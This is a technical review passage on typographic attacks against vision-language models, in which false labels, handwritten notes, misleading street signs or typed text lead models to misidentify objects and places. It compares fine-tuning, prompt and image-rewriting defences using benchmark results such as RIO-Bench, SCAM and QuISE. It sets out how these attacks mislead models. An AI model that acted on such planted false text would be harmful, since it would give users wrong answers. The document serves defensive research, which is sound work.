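Deng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions about scanned documents from the DocVQA dataset. As in their other tests, they put the true, false and irrelevant texts in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the average across the three kinds of text.

| Model | No added text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text | Average with text |
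|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, untrained | 53.6 | 90.8 | 10.0 | 52.4 | 51.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 52.2 | 75.5 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 56.17 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 90.5 | 95.1 | 57.5 | 89.9 | 80.83 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 93.1 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 88.97 |

With no added text, the models read almost as well after training as before. Qwen lost 0.2 points, which is two questions in a thousand. LLaVA lost 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score, about 1.6 points.

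This is weak evidence that conflict training leaves reading intact, because the training never set text in the image against anything else in the image. In one DocVQA example, the page is a conference programme and the question is when the question-and-answer session takes place. The programme gives 12:25 to 12:58, while the false typed description gives 2:00 to 5:00. To answer from the image, a model has to read the programme. Training a model to answer from the image instead of typed text therefore rewards reading on a document, whereas training it to answer from the appearance of an apple instead of the label on it could discourage reading. This also explains the higher averages, since all of the improvement came from the questions with false typed text.

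The result shows that a short round of LoRA training on everyday photographs doesn't necessarily make a model lose its ability to read. But the experiment tests for forgetting in general, and the danger with false labels is more specific.

After training, the models made less use of correct typed text. A true description added 37.2 points to LLaVA's accuracy on documents before training and 23.3 after. For Qwen, the benefit fell from 4.6 points to 2.8. The descriptions helped LLaVA more because it could answer only about half of the questions from the page alone. By the break-even calculation used earlier for photographs, training improves LLaVA's results on documents only if more than about 32% of the relevant descriptions are false. For Qwen, which can usually find the answer on the page, the figure is about 7%.

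After training models on MMMC, Zhang and colleagues ran benchmarks that included OCRBench, the reading test. They show the OCRBench changes only on a chart, relative to each model's score before this training, and don't discuss reading separately. InstructBLIP's heavy losses came with a general collapse in performance, so they are weak evidence about reading in particular. As in Deng and colleagues' data, no training example rewarded a model for ignoring words in an image.

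### Object and reading questions about the same scene

A fair test for labels must include false rendered text and ask about both the object and the writing. RIO-Bench (the Read-or-Ignore Benchmark) does this within a single scene. Waseda and colleagues started with photographs from TextVQA, which already had questions about the writing in them. The photographs came from Open Images, a larger collection that also lists the objects in each picture, so the researchers could add a question about an object to each one. They then made versions with a misleading word printed on the picture.

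| | No added word | Misleading word added |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an object | Tests ordinary recognition | Tests whether the model is misled |
| Question about the writing | Tests ordinary reading | Tests whether the model reads the right words |

For the reading questions, the language model Llama-3 chose a word that contradicted the right answer but was of the same type, such as "Go" when the answer was "Stop". The benchmark has 21,953 scenes for training and 3,166 for testing. Using the same scene for object and reading questions matters because object tests often use clear photographs of one thing, while reading tests use crowded pages. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second because of the pictures.

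Waseda and colleagues compared three defences on six models. The first is a prompting method from Cheng and colleagues' work on typographic attacks. The model describes the picture's visual features, then receives the question again along with that description, which roughly doubles the time per answer. The other two defences are supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on 16,000 examples. One uses only object questions, each with a false word in the picture. The other uses half object questions and half reading questions, also with misleading words in the pictures.

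Both kinds of training nearly eliminated the effect of false words on multiple-choice object questions. The untrained models scored 51–74%, and the trained ones scored 93–99%. The prompt was much less effective, with scores of 58–79%, and it made two of the six models worse. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the reading questions with no misleading word added.

| Model | Untrained | Two-step prompt | Trained on object questions only | Trained on object and reading questions |
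|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.5 | 50.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 65.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 72.3 | 71.1 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

Training on object questions alone lowered reading accuracy in every model, by 4 to 39 points. Replacing half of those examples with reading questions prevented most or all of this loss, and no model lost more than 1.6 points on object questions compared with object-only training. When a misleading word was added to the reading questions, mixed training also improved accuracy compared with before fine-tuning, from 78.1% to 85.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although SmolVLM barely changed.

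This is the best direct evidence that a model can learn to resist false labels and still read. But the training and test questions came from the same collection, so the models had already been trained on this type of reading question. Llama's 16-point gain is more likely to come from learning the expected form of answer than from an improvement in visual perception.

### What the high scores leave open

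The multiple-choice scores may overstate how well the trained models recognise objects. The false word printed on the picture is always one of the three wrong options, so a model that reads it can rule out that option. After mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.0% with no false word and 99.2% with a false word close in meaning to the right answer. That is about 63 mistakes in 3,166 questions without the false word and 25 with it. Three of the other models also scored higher with these words than without them, which suggests that they learned to read the added word and reject it.

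The scores for open-ended object questions have a different problem. The measure takes the five object names closest to the model's answer, gives a point if a correct name is among them, and subtracts a point if the printed word is among them:

score = [correct name in top five] − [printed word in top five]

A model that correctly answers "apple" for an apple labelled "pear" scores 1 − 1 = 0 if "pear" is one of the five names closest to "apple". An answer unrelated to either word also scores 0. This may be why Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after mixed training, scored 59.3 with distant words but only 44.2 with close ones, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was higher with close words.

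Because the added words are always false, RIO-Bench can reveal a model that can no longer read text or doesn't use it, but not one that discounts correct labels when identifying objects. To check for this, a developer could print the object's correct name on half of the test pictures and measure how much it helps, particularly where the object is partly hidden.

It is also unclear how training only on objects damaged the model. Waseda and colleagues compared where LLaVA-1.5-7B attended when asked a particular question and when asked for a general description. When the model trained only on objects answered "computer monitor" instead of "iMac", as described earlier, it had attended to both the right word and a misleading "dell". The researchers interpret this as the model forgetting how to read. The model may instead have been answering out of habit, since all 16,000 training answers were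 either option letters or object names. Asking it to copy out the word would help distinguish the two explanations.

The prompt's effect is easier to interpret because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. If the model reads less well with the prompt, the cause must be how it uses the text, since the same model can still recognise the letters. The next results show how large this decline can be.

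### Documents and charts after training on RIO-Bench

Waseda and colleagues also tested four of the models on charts, documents, diagrams and infographics, none of which appeared in the extra training. The table gives percentage accuracy on DocVQA and ChartQA, which asks about charts.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Two-step prompt | Object questions only | Object and reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
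| DocVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.8 | 23.5 | 12.2 | 27.0 |
| DocVQA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27.8 | 27.2 | 5.1 | 24.5 |
| DocVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.4 | 56.7 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| DocVQA | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 81.3 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 89.6 |
| ChartQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.9 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 17.7 |
| ChartQA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 19.1 | 18.7 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.0 | 56.7 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| ChartQA | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 29.7 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 68.8 |

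The two-step prompt lowered Qwen's DocVQA score by 38 points without changing the model's weights. A developer who saw such a drop after fine-tuning might conclude that the model had lost the ability to read text, when it had only stopped using the text in its answers.

Object-only training lowered Qwen's score by 3 points on documents but 16 on charts, so testing on DocVQA alone would have made the damage look minor. Mixed training kept Qwen within 2 points of its original score on all four tests. LLaVA-1.5-13B did less well, losing between 1.6 and 3.3 points on each test. It lost 3.3 points on documents, so training on words in scenes didn't fully preserve its ability to read pages.

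Llama's average over the four tests rose from 53.6% to 64.5% after object-only training, although the same training lowered its score on RIO-Bench's reading questions. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can lose the ability to read words in scenes but still read documents. But Llama's DocVQA score fell by 5.6 points. The rise in the average came mostly from diagrams and charts, where the model scored so low before training that the format of its answers may have been the main problem.

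### Training models to use the text in images

Some developers have the opposite problem. Their models read rendered text well but don't use it fully, so the developers train them to rely on it more.

Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOCR*, printed each question on a white strip below its picture and typed only a general instruction to answer the question in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored an average of 6.9 points lower on four benchmarks than it did with typed questions, and 12.7 points lower on WeMath, a mathematics test. Peng and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 8,500 mathematics problems, all with printed questions. They varied the font, colour and size at random so that the model couldn't rely on one style of lettering. They left the reward unchanged, but the model could no longer earn it reliably without reading the question in the image.

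After training, the researchers went back to typed questions for testing. The table compares this method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of GRPO on the same problems with typed questions.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, typed questions | GRPO, printed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 79.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| InfographicVQA | 79.7 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| MathVista | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 22.5 | 24.9 |

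The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and the improvement on charts suggests that training with printed questions also helped the model read other text in images. There was no such gain on WeMath, where the model scored 64.0% when trained with printed questions and 65.3% when trained with typed ones. The final tests used typed questions, so they don't measure how much of the original gap the training closed.

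Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, so they needed no stronger model as a teacher. They gave the model problems as text and kept the worked solutions that reached the right answer. They then paired each solution with an image of the same problem and trained the model to reproduce the solution from the image.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised accuracy on images of grade-school mathematics problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, and on typed problems from 93.6% to 94.1%. Some of the benefit extended to other subjects. InternVL3-8B, trained on the same mathematics problems, improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on images of general-knowledge questions. A version of the method that also trained the encoder reached 91.3% on the mathematics images without filtering out wrong solutions, and 92.6% with filtering. The models seem to have learned mainly to write out their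 working when the problem came as an image, which repairs the second kind of damage.

Neither study tested the effect on text dominance. Sun and colleagues' training images contain only a written problem, so there is no object for the text to contradict, and following the text is always right. Peng and colleagues' training images are diagrams, and the question printed with them makes no false claim about them. Their tests include HallusionBench, which uses misleading pictures and questions. The model scored 69.1% on it after training with printed questions and 68.9% after training with typed ones, but these scores don't measure whether it would call an apple labelled "pear" a pear.

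The effect could plausibly go in either direction. Rewarding a model for acting on printed words may make it more likely to treat them as true. But Peng and colleagues' model still had to use the diagram to solve the problem, so its training also exercised combining text with images. The untrained models on RIO-Bench offer a little indirect evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weakest reader, lost the least accuracy to false words on object questions, at 20 points. But Qwen3-VL-8B read far better and lost only 24, while SmolVLM read less well than Qwen3 and lost 41. These results suggest that better reading doesn't necessarily bring much greater text dominance. Running RIO-Bench's object questions before and after either kind of training would be an easy way to find out.

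### Protecting reading with the training data

The best-supported way to preserve reading ability is to include reading questions in the conflict training. In the RIO-Bench comparison, the two training sets were the same size and the training settings were identical, so the reading questions probably explain the difference. In a test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, more data helped up to about 16,000 examples and made little difference beyond that, so this approach doesn't require an enormous dataset.

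The evidence for adding document pages is less direct. Training on questions about text in street and shop scenes preserved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on charts, which object-only training had lowered by 16 points, so reading practice seems to carry over between kinds of image. The small losses for LLaVA-1.5-13B suggest that the carryover isn't always complete, and reading a document requires skills that reading a shop sign doesn't, such as following a table across a page. A developer whose users upload invoices should therefore include some in the training data, but Waseda and colleagues' results don't show how many.

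Pairing questions about one picture also requires the model to use the question. It can't otherwise answer both "What is this?" and "What does the label say?" about the same labelled apple. If all the reading questions were about documents and all the object questions about fruit, the model could instead learn to read pages and ignore labels on fruit. Waseda and colleagues prevented this shortcut by drawing both halves of their mixed set from the same collection of scenes. They didn't compare it with a mixture of unrelated pictures, so the size of the benefit from pairing is unknown.

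Mixing typed and printed questions can lower scores. When Peng and colleagues printed half of the training questions and typed the rest, the model averaged 49.3% over four mathematics tests, compared with 50.3% for all typed and 51.3% for all printed. They argue that the two formats pull the model in different directions. But these differences are small, and mixing did little or no harm in another of their experiments. There, they sampled half of the answers to each problem from a typed question and half from a printed one, and compared them within the same group. This scored 52.3% on a slightly different set of tests, against 52.6% for all printed questions, and it did better than all printed questions on a smaller model. This evidence gives developers little reason to avoid mixtures, but they should test the ones they use.

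Another approach gives the question to the vision encoder, so that it can retain information about the text when needed. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives a written instruction along with the image. The researchers printed the name of one ImageNet category on a picture of another. Depending on the instruction, the encoder's output could represent either the object or the word, and an instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more resistant to false names. This removes the limit described earlier for encoders that never receive the question. The tests concern classification, so they don't establish how well such an encoder would read a full page inside an assistant.

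### Limiting how much the weights change

Fine-tuning can damage a model's reading even when it trains only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. Waseda and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 throughout, and object-only training still lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's reading score from 54.5% to 15.3%. The behavior rewarded in training mattered far more than the use of LoRA.

A developer can also choose which part of the model to train. Waseda and colleagues compared three options with the mixed set of object and reading questions. One option, raised at the end of the last section, is to train the encoder in place while keeping the language model fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

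| Model | Part trained | Objects, false words added | Reading, no added words | Reading, misleading words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vision encoder | 83.8 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model | 97.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Both | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision encoder | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
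| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Language model | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training the encoder alone was the worst choice for both models. In LLaVA, it modestly improved performance on objects but lowered reading performance by 8 points, even though half of the training questions required reading. In Qwen, both reading scores stayed exactly the same, so the training may have changed the encoder very little, and a higher learning rate might have given a different result. Training the language model alone gave nearly all the benefit. It didn't preserve reading performance any better than training both parts, but it is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to keep the encoder unchanged for other uses.

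Sun and colleagues also found that training the language model helped more than training the encoder. Self-distillation brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 92.7% on the mathematics images when only the language model was trained, compared with 85.3% when only the encoder was. Training only the encoder worked much better here than in the RIO-Bench comparison, perhaps because the model didn't have to choose between an object and a word and only had to start working through a problem it could already read.

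In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. Zhang and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.01, together with LoRA, and InstructBLIP still collapsed. A stronger penalty might have prevented that, but it would also have limited the intended change. The penalty also applies only to answers the model gives in training, so if no training questions involve reading, the model's answers to reading questions can change without much effect on the penalty.

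The weight averaging that preserved CLIP's other abilities is easy to apply to LoRA. If W is the original matrix and W + BA the fine-tuned one, then

(1 − α) × W + α × (W + BA) = W + αBA

Averaging is therefore the same as scaling down the added matrices, and a developer can try several values of α without retraining. The evidence that averaging works comes from CLIP, so the developer should also test it on the assistant. These tests should measure, at each value of α, copying, resistance to false labels, accuracy on questions about documents and scenes, and the benefit of correct text.

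## Testing the fix outside its training data

A model that has learned to resist false labels in one printed font may still call an apple a pear when someone labels it "pear" by hand. To judge a claimed fix, a tester has to change whatever stayed the same in training and see how much of the gain remains. The tester should run each test on the model before and after fine-tuning, since the original model may already do well on some tests.

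### A test plan

| What changes | How to test it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Font and position | Print false words in fonts, sizes and places that the training data didn't use | The model learned what the added words look like |
| Handwriting | Photograph real objects with handwritten notes | The model resists only digital lettering |
| Objects and words | After training on fruit, test on tools and vehicles | The model learned which names to favour or reject |
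| Typed to rendered | After training on false typed text, put the same claims in the image | The model learned to distrust the prompt, but not to check claims against visible objects |
| Rendered to typed | After training on false labels, type the same claims in the prompt | The model learned to discount labels but still defers to the user |
| Input order | Put the image before the typed text, then after it | The model favours one position in the input |
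| Question format | Ask for a free answer as well as a choice between options | The model learned to rule out the option that matches the false word |

A model that ignored all text could pass every test, so each test also needs examples with correct text and questions that require reading. It is best for the first tests to change only one thing from the training data. If a model trained on printed fruit labels fails on a saw with a handwritten note, the cause could be the saw or the handwriting.

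For a model without this fine-tuning, a false word's appearance matters much less than its meaning. On 600 attacked questions, *QuISE* compared five changes to a word's appearance, such as a new font or a slight blur, with five changes that removed or replaced its meaning. Changing the appearance raised two assistants' average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%, while changing the meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on pictures without the false words. So if a fine-tuned model's resistance varies a lot between fonts, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. Badly warped and very faint words are also worth testing, because *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* describes them as plausible ways around its method of switching off attention heads.

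New objects and new words need separate tests. For a model trained on fruit, a saw labelled "pear" tests a new object with a familiar word, and an apple labelled "hammer" tests a familiar object with a new word. If the model fails only on the saw, it may have learned to prefer the names of fruit. If it fails only on the apple, it may have learned a list of words to reject. Some drop in performance is normal, and Dassen and colleagues found one when they tested concepts left out of training.

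To compare typed and rendered text fairly, a tester should give the model the same claim in both forms. The form can matter a lot, even for recent models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* includes a test in which a single passage contradicted what the model had learned. On one question set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it was an image as when it was typed. For GPT-5.4, the ratio was about 1.4. Testing with typed text alone would have made both models look more resistant to the passage than they were. However, the images were pages of text, so the result may not apply to photos of labelled objects.

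Input order matters because many models in that study changed which passage they favoured, typed or rendered, when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the image in both orders on the same questions. The study also found that highlighting just the answer in a rendered passage shifted a model's preference much more than recolouring the whole page, so a tester should include labels with the false word in red or on a bright background. For typed claims, a tester can repeat the pressure, as Zhang and colleagues did for up to four rounds.

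Scoring for free-form answers should accept "an apple with a label that reads 'pear'". In multiple-choice tests, some questions should leave the false word out of the options.

### Handwritten notes and their digital copies

The SCAM photographs, which Westerhoff and colleagues collected, suit the handwriting test well. Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 object names and 206 written words, compared with 100 of each in the next largest set.

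Every photograph has two other versions. In one, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they put the word back digitally, matching the original ink colour but always using the Roboto font. All three versions show the same scene, so a tester can separate the effect of the word from the difficulty of recognising the object.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models that, like CLIP, match images with captions, and 12 assistants. The assistants chose between the object and the written word, such as "clock" and "taxi", and the researchers randomized the order of the two options. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the assistants.

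| Assistant | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Digital and handwritten words had much the same effect on the 12 assistants, whose accuracy averaged 74.4% with digital words and 72.0% with handwritten ones. The CLIP-like models lost more accuracy with digital words, an average of 36 points compared with 26 for handwriting.

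The agreement is weaker for individual photographs. On average, the assistants answered wrongly on 325 photographs with handwritten words, and they also answered wrongly on the digital copies of only 201 of these (62%). For CLIP-like models that did well without any words, the figure was 95%. The averages can also hide large differences for a single assistant. Gemma 3 12B did 13 points better with digital words, while InternVL3.5-8B did 11 points worse with them in the tests for *QuISE*.

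These results support using digital words for large, cheap tests of models that haven't had conflict training, but they don't show that training on digital words teaches a model to resist handwriting. Before conflict training, two kinds of text can mislead a model equally often because it reads both, but training on one kind may teach it to recognise and reject only that kind. The next table uses made-up accuracies to show how the SCAM photographs could reveal this.

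| Model | No word | Digital word | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| After training that transfers | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| After training that doesn't transfer | 98% | 97% | 63% |

A tester who used only digital words would choose the third model. Transfer can vary widely. For example, PAINT, the weight-averaging repair for CLIP, helped far more with handwritten labels in one test than in another.

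SCAM is a limited test of a trained model. It offers only two answers, so a model that has learned to reject the word on the note will choose the right one without looking at the object. The written words are also unrelated to the objects, although words close in meaning to the right answer mislead models more. A tester can fix both problems by asking open questions and adding notes with plausible wrong names. The photographs are public, so they may also be in a model's training data. New ones are easy to take, but a small set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 photographs and 1.5 points with 1,000.

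Researchers need to test the whole assistant, even if the fix changes only the vision encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different encoder. When the encoders were tested on their own, handwritten words lowered the new one's accuracy by 25 points, compared with 65 for the original. But the assistant's accuracy with handwritten words was lower with the new encoder, at 45.5%, than with the original, at 54.7%. Its accuracy without words also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%. The researchers hadn't tuned the training settings for the new encoder, so a more careful replacement might do better.

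### Rewriting suspect text at run time

Fine-tuning also has to outperform defences that don't change the model's weights. The simplest is a warning in the prompt, but adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made little difference to the assistants' performance on SCAM. When Li and colleagues tried a longer defence prompt on false street signs, it raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed from 14.2% to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 32.8% to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both noticing the conflict and locating the scene.

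*QuISE* describes a more elaborate defence that replaces suspect text in the image. The assistant first answers the question from the original picture. It then reads the text in the picture and selects any that might affect its answer, while a text detector locates the text. Other software erases the selected text and makes two edited pictures, filling each with different words unrelated to the question or the scene. If the assistant gives the same valid answer to both, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original one.

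For an apple labelled "pear", the replacement words might be "method" and "theory". The assistant should answer "apple" both times when asked "What is this?", so the system uses that answer. If the question is "What does the label say?", the two answers should differ, and the system goes back to "pear".

The paper measures the benefit with a recovery rate and the damage with a harm rate:

recovery rate = wrong answers corrected / answers that were right without the false text but wrong with it

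harm rate = right answers spoiled / answers that were right despite the false text

Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without false text. When false text is added, it gets 40 of those 90 wrong and still misses the other 10. If the defence corrects 28 of the 40 new mistakes but makes one of the 50 remaining correct answers wrong, the recovery rate is 70%, the harm rate is 2%, and accuracy rises from 50% to 77%.

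The next table gives results, in percentages, on 8,558 attacked pictures, including the handwritten and digital versions of SCAM. The "inspection prompt" column is for a defence that prompts the assistant to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Assistant | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, inspection prompt | Accuracy, rewriting | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
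| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

Rewriting corrected 67.9–75.0% of the mistakes caused by false text, compared with 18.8–29.2% for the inspection prompt. The low harm rate covers only attacked pictures, so it doesn't measure harm on ordinary ones. On ordinary pictures, rewriting caused no new mistakes in 9,006 answers to questions that didn't require reading. But on questions about writing in a scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80.5% of its original score.

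Reading scores can drop because the two edited pictures may produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a user asks whether a sign shows platform 4, and it does. If the system replaces the number with "method" in one picture and "theory" in the other, the assistant may answer "no" both times, and the system would accept that answer. Comparing two edits still helps a great deal. With a single edit, Qwen kept 40.5% of its reading score. With three edits whose answers all had to agree, it kept 83.2%, though the recovery rate fell slightly.

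The method also adds a lot of work at run time. For a picture with one suspect label, the assistant has to answer the original question, read the text, select the label, check the possible replacements and answer twice more. This takes at least six calls instead of one, and other software has to find, erase and redraw the text. A picture without text needs less work because the system stops before editing. The paper gives no running times.

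Fine-tuning looks better than rewriting on the available figures. Waseda and colleagues' mixed training nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes on questions about objects when false words were present, with almost no loss of reading ability and no extra calls. But that test closely resembled the training data, and neither study tested the other's method. A fair comparison would test both methods on new photographs, with the same questions about objects and writing. Unlike fine-tuning, rewriting works on closed models whose weights a developer can't change.

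### Describing the picture before reading the prompt

Rewriting doesn't affect typed text, but a developer can have the model look at the image before it sees that text. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* with two calls to the same model. In the first call, the model gets the image and the question and describes what it sees. In the second, it gets the question, the description and the typed text, but no image. Its instructions are to prefer the description over the text when the description is confident and the two conflict.

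The test used 499 pictures of unusual scenes, with typed text that supported the answer someone would expect without seeing the picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The "firm instruction" column uses a single prompt that strongly tells the model to prioritize the image. The "false text" column already includes a milder version of this instruction.

| Model | No text | False text | False text, firm instruction | False text, two calls |
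|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 58.8 |

GPT-5.1's score rose from 7.9% to 84.2%, but false text caused only part of the original problem. The model scored 26.3% with no text, probably because the questions lead it to answer based on what is usual. The other five models did better with false text than with none. The instruction to prefer the image may partly explain this, and a false description may also be a clue to which detail is unusual.

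GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% when both calls included the typed text, and 20.5 points higher when the first call left it out. Kimi K2.5 did worse when the text was withheld, and Qwen3-VL Instruct did best with a single ordinary prompt. Developers therefore need to test the method on the model they plan to use.

The result also depended heavily on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote it for the main test. When GPT-4o wrote new text for 100 of the pictures, two calls raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68.0% with a single prompt to 85.0%, a gain of 17 points compared with 76 in the main test. If one language model wrote all the false descriptions in a training set, the test set should include some from another.

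### Whether results from older small models still apply

Much of the fine-tuning evidence comes from models with about seven billion parameters released between 2023 and 2025. Stronger models often make far fewer of these errors before any fine-tuning. LLaVA-1.6-7B lost 39 points to handwritten words on SCAM, while GPT-4o lost fewer than 3, so training could not improve GPT-4o much on that test. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The three LLaVA-1.6 models in the SCAM table share a vision encoder, and the 13B version did no better than the 7B one. The 34B version did much better, but it also uses a language model from a different family.

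A model that scores well on SCAM can still be misled by other text in images. In the tests for *QuISE*, GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of the SCAM questions correctly without any defence, but only 54.8% when a vision-language model had written misleading text for each picture. The false street signs also affected all 20 models that Li and colleagues tested, including several from 2026. The next table gives some of their results. The location score is 100 for the exact place and halves with every 138 km of error. For false signs that named a place on the map, the last column gives the percentage of answers within 50 km of that place.

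| Model | Original signs | Signs removed | False signs | Answers near the false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2 | 45.6 | 40.2 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 37.8 | 28.1 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 25.9 | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |

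Newer and larger models were not consistently more resistant to false signs. Gemini 3.1 Pro located scenes better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave slightly more answers near the false place. The larger Qwen3-VL model did better than the smaller one with the original signs but worse with false ones. The prompt required coordinates immediately, so these results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

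Other behaviour has changed sharply between generations. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open models questions about completely black images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected that the picture was missing but still invented an answer in 25.5% of cases, and the 72B version did so in 40.1%. The two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or described the image as blank in 93–98% of cases. This test contained no misleading text, but it shows why developers can't assume that a weakness in Qwen2.5-VL remains in its successor.

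The older fine-tuning studies are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much a current model would gain. For example, a model trained only on object questions can lose reading ability. The newer tests can't show how much conflict training a model has already had, because the researchers tested finished models. Li and colleagues suggest that standard training may include too few deliberate conflicts between text and scene, but their results can't confirm this. If a laboratory has already trained a model on such conflicts, more of the same training may add little.
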